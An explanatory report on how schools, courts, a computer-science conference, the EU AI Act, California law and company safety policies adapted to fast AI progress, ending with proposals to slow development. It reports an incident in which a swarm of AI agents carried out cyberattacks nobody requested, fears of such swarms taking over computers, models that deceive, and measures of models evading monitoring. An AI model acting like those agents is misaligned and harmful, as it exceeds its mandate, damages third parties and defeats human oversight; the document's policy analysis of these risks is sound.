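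### Schools and universities

Teachers had long accepted essays written at home as students' own work, using software to catch copying from published texts. That software couldn't catch essays written by ChatGPT, which produced a new one each time. Within about two weeks of ChatGPT's release, Darren Hick, a philosopher at Furman University in South Carolina, caught a student who had used it to write an essay. In early January 2023, New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks, though students could still use it on their own phones. The schools lifted the ban in May, and the head of the school system said the initial fear had overlooked what AI could do for students.

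Many universities turned to AI detectors. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because it was too inaccurate. By OpenAI's figures, it recognized only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors that year on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Such detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words.

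AI-text detectors have improved a great deal. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* collects tests of one detector, Pangram. It caught all 297 AI passages written from basic prompts, and 90% of passages when the prompt asked for a particular author's style. It flagged none of 306 research abstracts written before language models existed. But none of these texts were student essays, and zero errors in 306 abstracts is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. When Vanderbilt University switched off its detector in August 2023, it calculated that a 1% rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year.

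The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many students cheat. A detector might flag 90% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. If 100 out of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it would flag 90 of them and nine human-written ones, so one accusation in 11 would be wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it would flag 18 of them and about ten human-written ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. Wrongly accused students usually can't prove their innocence. Australian Catholic University recorded almost 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigating. It stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

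Teachers who don't use AI detectors also often miss AI-written work. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. They reported in 2024 that 94% of these submissions raised no suspicion among markers, and that the AI answers received higher grades on average than those of real students. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates published by the Higher Education Policy Institute in February 2025, 88% said they had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 18% said they had put AI-written text directly into it. The Guardian found that British universities proved about five cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24. Many of the 18% may not have broken any rules, but 180 per 1,000 is so far above five that most forbidden use probably goes undetected.

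The more durable response has been to watch students work. In 2025 the University of Sydney divided assessment into supervised tasks, where staff can forbid AI, and open ones, where students may use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of the blue booklets used for handwritten exams had risen by 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a London-based professional body, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating had become too sophisticated to prevent. Cheating remains a problem, and *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a West Virginia University newsletter, listed an exam-fraud case at Brown University among the academic news of early summer.

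### Who adapted faster, and why

The table sets the dates side by side. The figures in brackets are the approximate months since the step above.

| Step | Research (STOC) | Courts (United States) | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old norm | Anonymous papers, no limit per author | Lawyers vouch for what they sign | Essays written at home count as the student's own |
| Capability | About May 2026: AI solves research problems | November 2022: ChatGPT | November 2022: ChatGPT |
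| First visible failure | Summer 2026: submissions jump at other conferences (1–4) | March 2023: Avianca brief (3) | December 2022: essay at Furman (under 1) |
| First response | September 2026: new rules announced (0–3) | May 2023: standing order in Texas (3) | January 2023: New York City ban (under 1) |
| Revised norm | November 2026: rules take effect (1–2) | July 2024: national ethics opinion (14) | Early 2025: Sydney's two kinds of task (25) |
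| Total | About 6 months | 20 months | 27 months |

The last row, where STOC looks much the fastest, compares one conference with a national profession and with a single university that moved earlier than many others. An individual judge responded within six months of ChatGPT's release, and many teachers must have changed an assignment within weeks. The starting date for research is also a judgement, because AI could help write papers well before 2026, though not yet well enough to overwhelm a committee.

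STOC moved quickly partly because its committee had to publish a call for papers for November and couldn't put off the decision. Members of FOCS, another leading conference in the same field, saw the same flood. They discussed changes at a meeting on 9 November, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions until 4 January through *FOCS community survey*, without a binding vote. FOCS doesn't need new rules until 2027 and will be able to see how STOC's worked, so its slower pace doesn't necessarily mean it is more conservative.

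In the courts, the visibility of the failure seems to have mattered more than short cycles, since a judge can issue an order on any day of the year. Anyone can look up a citation, and if the case doesn't exist, the error is proven. An AI-written essay leaves no such proof, which helps explain why universities spent two years on detectors. Visibility made judges respond quickly, but it didn't stop citations to nonexistent cases.

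Having a body that can set and enforce rules helps too. STOC can refuse any paper that breaks its rules. Courts can punish lawyers but have less power over people representing themselves. A university can announce a policy in a day, but hundreds of lecturers then have to redesign their courses. The Fifth Circuit complicates this explanation because it could have made a rule but decided it didn't need one. If Rule 11 already covers invented cases, a court without a special AI rule may not be lagging.

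Cost may matter as much as any of these. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute or two, but replacing an essay with a 20-minute oral exam in a course of 300 students takes 100 hours of paid examiner time every year. The cases also differ in who is harmed. STOC's committee would have had to read the extra papers itself, whereas a university that goes on accepting AI essays is little affected at first, because the harm falls on its graduates and their employers. Three cases are too few to separate so many explanations. Comparing several hundred universities with different budgets and governing bodies would be a much better test.

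### New rules for old models

Several of the revised norms also went out of date quickly. In early 2023 teachers often advised each other to set essays on recent events, because ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021. Web search made that advice useless. For its 2026 conference, STOC treated AI largely as an assistant. Its *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini to help them find mistakes before the deadline. STOC's AI policy, which ITCS broadly adopted, allowed only humans as authors. A year later the committee was preparing for papers whose human authors might not understand them. Even the 2027 rules changed between announcement and deadline. STOC told authors in its call for papers to post their work on the public archive arXiv, but the organizers later published the submissions themselves.

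Judge Starr's 2023 certificate relies on lawyers knowing when they have used generative AI. This autumn a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, and the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer shown during an ordinary internet search. A lawyer could sincerely certify that they hadn't used AI and still file such a citation. The older duty to check that a case exists covers this mistake because it applies wherever the citation came from.

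STOC's video requirement may be the next rule to become outdated. Fortnow wrote in September that AI could generate a video of an author explaining a paper, but that this was still prohibitively expensive. If the price fell as fast as the price of answering benchmark questions, about 13-fold a year, a fake video that cost $1,000 today would cost under $80 by next autumn's deadline. A live interview would be harder to fake, but at 15 minutes each, interviews for 1,665 papers would take more than 400 hours.

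## Laws, regulators and company safety rules

Courts, schools and conferences mostly make rules for people who use AI. Governments also regulate the companies that build it, and those companies write their own safety policies. A law can take years to pass, while a company can rewrite its policy in days. In the autumn of 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing the technology down so that institutions could keep up.

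### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, explains that the proposal sorted AI by risk. For example, a program that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but not one that recommends songs.

This works for single-purpose tools, but a general-purpose model can do both jobs and thousands of others. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, was working on this problem before ChatGPT launched and adopted its version of the law six days after the launch, on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and that December negotiators agreed on a chapter about general-purpose models. That filled the biggest gap in the proposal about a year after ChatGPT made it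 obvious, which is quick for a legislature. The new duties began to apply 20 months after the agreement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text, including general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on "unacceptable" uses begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
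| 27 July 2026 | Amending law postpones the high-risk duties, which were due on 2 August |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on two more kinds of AI system begin |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices |

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is part of a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU published the final text on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline and at what the law firm Garrigues calls "the very last minute". Companies therefore had to spend the first half of the year preparing for a deadline that might change.

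FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the EU wanted technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began. The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, but without one it has to guess what a regulator will accept. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

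The Commission first proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than a final date. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. Fixed dates let companies plan and don't give standards committee members a reason to delay. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

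The postponement for stand-alone systems is 16 months. The postponed rules won't be out of date by then, even though AI will probably improve a great deal. A duty to let a person override a hiring tool suits a tool from 2027 as well as one from 2021, and the Act's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers agents without naming them. The delay harms job applicants and borrowers, who have to wait longer for the protection.

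Other critics object to the duties themselves. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, so Brussels only gained more time. Change did come quickly on one narrow subject. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect just over a year after the Commission published its package. Few people wanted to defend such systems in public, and a ban needs no technical standard to define "appropriate".

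### Why laws count operations

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", including safety testing, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from that much computation.

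California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

Legislators care about capability, but it is hard to write into a law. Benchmarks saturate, experts disagree about what they measure, and nobody can run one on a model that doesn't exist yet. A compute threshold is much easier to set, because a developer has to plan its compute before training starts. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of these chips need a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour per chip, this costs about $140 million,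 and 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so a university is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

### How better methods erode a threshold

A given amount of compute yields more capability every year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and fall below 10^25 after about 15 months. Reaching that point would take 20 months at fourfold a year and nine months at twentyfold.

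The worry that compute thresholds will miss capable models became a present one when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations in training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold may miss some quite capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

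When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. By the arithmetic above, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of improvement in training methods.

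A fixed threshold also becomes too low to single out the leading models. Frontier developers increase their training compute about fivefold a year, so more and more models cross 10^25, including some well behind the frontier. A legislator would have to lower the threshold about sixfold a year to keep covering every model above a certain level of capability, but raise it about fivefold a year to keep covering only the few leading models. In 2023 one threshold seemed to serve both aims, because only the leading models looked dangerous, but the thresholds needed for each move further apart every year.

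Both laws can be updated. The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. When it does, it must take better algorithms into account. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, so California's threshold will probably be slower to change.

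Regulators also depend on developers to say which models exceed the compute threshold. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, but that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate. Many of these are the newest leading models.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter, not as a way to judge whether a model is dangerous. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year and ten are dangerous. If a threshold picks out 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, inspectors can test those 30 thoroughly instead of testing all 500 superficially. Whether missing the other two is acceptable depends on how much harm they could do and whether the law offers another way to catch them, as EU law does.

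This defence still holds after Anthropic's disclosure, but less well for the Californian threshold than for the European one. If most recent Claude models used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, they are above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A threshold based on spending might last longer. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating whole companies according to what they spend on AI research and development. A company's spending doesn't fall when its methods improve, so algorithmic progress wouldn't weaken that threshold in the same way.

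### Rules that loosen with evidence

A rule can contain its own schedule for change. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decision after the AI has made it. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

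A hundred patients are enough to reveal a bad system but too few to reliably detect rare errors. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with the first 100, its true rate of serious error could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be only a 39% chance of seeing any such case in the first 500. Five hundred cases may be enough for acne creams, but a drug that can kill would need far more before anyone relaxed the checks.

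The stages also depend on the AI staying the same. If Nolla replaced its underlying model after the 500th patient, the 500 reviews would apply to a system no longer in use, and only the weekly sample would protect patients from new faults. A rule of this kind could restart the count whenever the developer makes a major change. It could also require a maximum error rate before moving to the next stage, since the number of patients alone doesn't show how well the system works.

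Utah's approach is a version of the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules for a company under supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later compared companies that entered it early with similar ones that entered later. Entry was associated with a 15% increase in the capital a company raised over the next two years and a 50% higher chance of raising any. This is one of the few measured results for sandboxes, and it doesn't show whether customers were safer. Investors may have taken admission as a sign of the regulator's approval.

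A sunset clause applies a rule in full from the start and then forces a decision on whether to keep it, whereas a sandbox starts small and expands if things go well. Texas has set sunset dates for its state agencies since 1977, and by its own count has abolished about 40 of them and merged or transferred about 50 more. So the dates sometimes matter, although Texas may have closed some of these agencies anyway.

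Utah's AI law also has a sunset clause. Legislators passed it in 2024 to expire in May 2025, then extended it to July 2027. The short first term made them review the law within about a year, but a review is only useful if someone has collected evidence in the meantime. A sandbox produces that evidence, so the two tools work better together.

### Company safety policies as fast private norms

Companies can revise their own rules without a sunset clause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safeguards Anthropic should have as its models reach certain levels of capability. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic then applied the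 standard as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons such as biological ones.

In the February 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. It also added regular public Risk Reports. Another version took effect in July.

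OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's dangerous capabilities and gave AI self-improvement its own category. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and judged that this wouldn't add much to the overall risk. In November 2026, it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who work inside the company and publish their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

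A company that can tighten a rule in a week can loosen it just as quickly, and both companies' policies take competitors' behaviour into account. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They can still change those frameworks, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Anthropic's Risk Reports show how quickly a company's safety practices can change in response to criticism. The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) had prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public text.

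The next report came out in August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies what changed in the 186-page document. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that a gap in one of its safety filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests.

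### A threshold that may have passed unnoticed

Anthropic's July policy includes a threshold for the speed of AI research, which Cotra summarises as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

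In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

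METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, based on METR's assessment of the speed-up and the policy, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

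Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In practice, the decision therefore depends on whether a company treats a threshold as crossed when it can't be sure. Anthropic acted on Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. By that standard, it would have treated the research-pace threshold as crossed in July. The choice of number is also fairly arbitrary. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the most serious level of self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

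The public learned of METR's view 113 days after 15 July. If time horizons double every four months, they nearly doubled in that time. So everyone else can be almost a doubling behind even where the company writes its own rule, measures itself and lets in an outside reviewer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains more generally in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

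### Slowing the technology down

The gap between a technology and its institutions can shrink if the technology slows down or the institutions adapt faster. In the simple model of catching up, people close 10% of the gap each month, and with a doubling time of 129 days their estimates settle at 5.1 times too low. If the technology advanced at half that speed, their estimates would settle at 2.3 times too low. To get the same result without slowing the technology, people would have to learn twice as fast.

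Over the past year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved toward supporting a slowdown in AI development. In June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In September he called for AI companies to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for doing so. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but made him fear that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

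Amodei thinks earlier calls to slow AI development made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, and researchers can learn from it. He believes an extra year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

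His plan starts with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', like the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, a step that makes it possible to check whether companies are keeping to the limits but doesn't itself slow progress.

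Later that month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three measures of the company's own activity: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company wants to notice if AI goes from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing the direction of the research. It also reports that Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

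The American government preferred a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

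### What a speed limit would measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on progress, based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on other metrics. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone.

Loss is attractive as a limit because companies already measure it and it falls smoothly. But in his reply of 4 December, Kaplan says that it has three drawbacks, which the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A company can shift the number by changing the make-up of its training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. The figures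 for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's AECI index illustrate the first problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was far more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A single limit for all companies would first require a common test.

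Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would cover more of what people worry about, but it would also give a company more numbers to argue over, as in the dispute about 1.97 and 2.

Outsiders have already learned a little more about the frontier from the exchange. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, a gap outsiders could only have guessed at a few months earlier.

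### Objections to pacing

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China may get the most powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop partly because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China while negotiating with it on safety, and he welcomes a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

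How much time American companies can gain for safety work by slowing down depends on how fast their rivals progress. Suppose the American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace by half. After a year they have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months for safety work, but their rivals have caught up. Each month gained uses up a month of the lead, so a six-month lead can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. If a shortage of chips held the rivals to three-quarters of their present speed, the same lead would last two years and provide 12 extra months. Rivals who learn by copying American models would also slow down somewhat, which would make the lead last longer.

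In June Anthropic proposed that developers in several countries agree to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Enforcing such an agreement may be harder than negotiating it. Anthropic compared the idea to nuclear arms control, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* points out that a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that the reward for cheating is enormous.

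Algorithmic progress weakens the monitoring of large data centres, just as it weakens legal thresholds. backslashN cites "Plan A", a proposal that would let researchers publish better methods freely because inspectors would watch every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. With those methods, clusters too small to be on the inspectors' list could start to matter. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because they can see what a company does with its chips, but they work only where the company or its government lets them in. Agreements between competitors to hold back a product can also break competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

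Some people suspect the motives behind these proposals. A limit on the speed of AI development could help a leading company keep its lead, and Anthropic has faced accusations of using regulation this way before. Anthropic answers that a company that slowed down alone would lose its influence over the others. That's plausible, but any competitor could say the same, so outsiders will have to judge the proposal by what Anthropic does once a common limit is available.

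Slower progress would also delay the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. His answer to this objection is that progress would still seem fast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay led to a million deaths, and that the alternative was some chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people. The delay would save lives on average if it lowered that chance by more than one in 8,000. People who think the danger is real will think a delay could easily do this. Those who think the danger is imaginary, or who expect companies and governments to waste the extra year, will think a million people would die for nothing. Measurements of loss or compute can't settle this disagreement.
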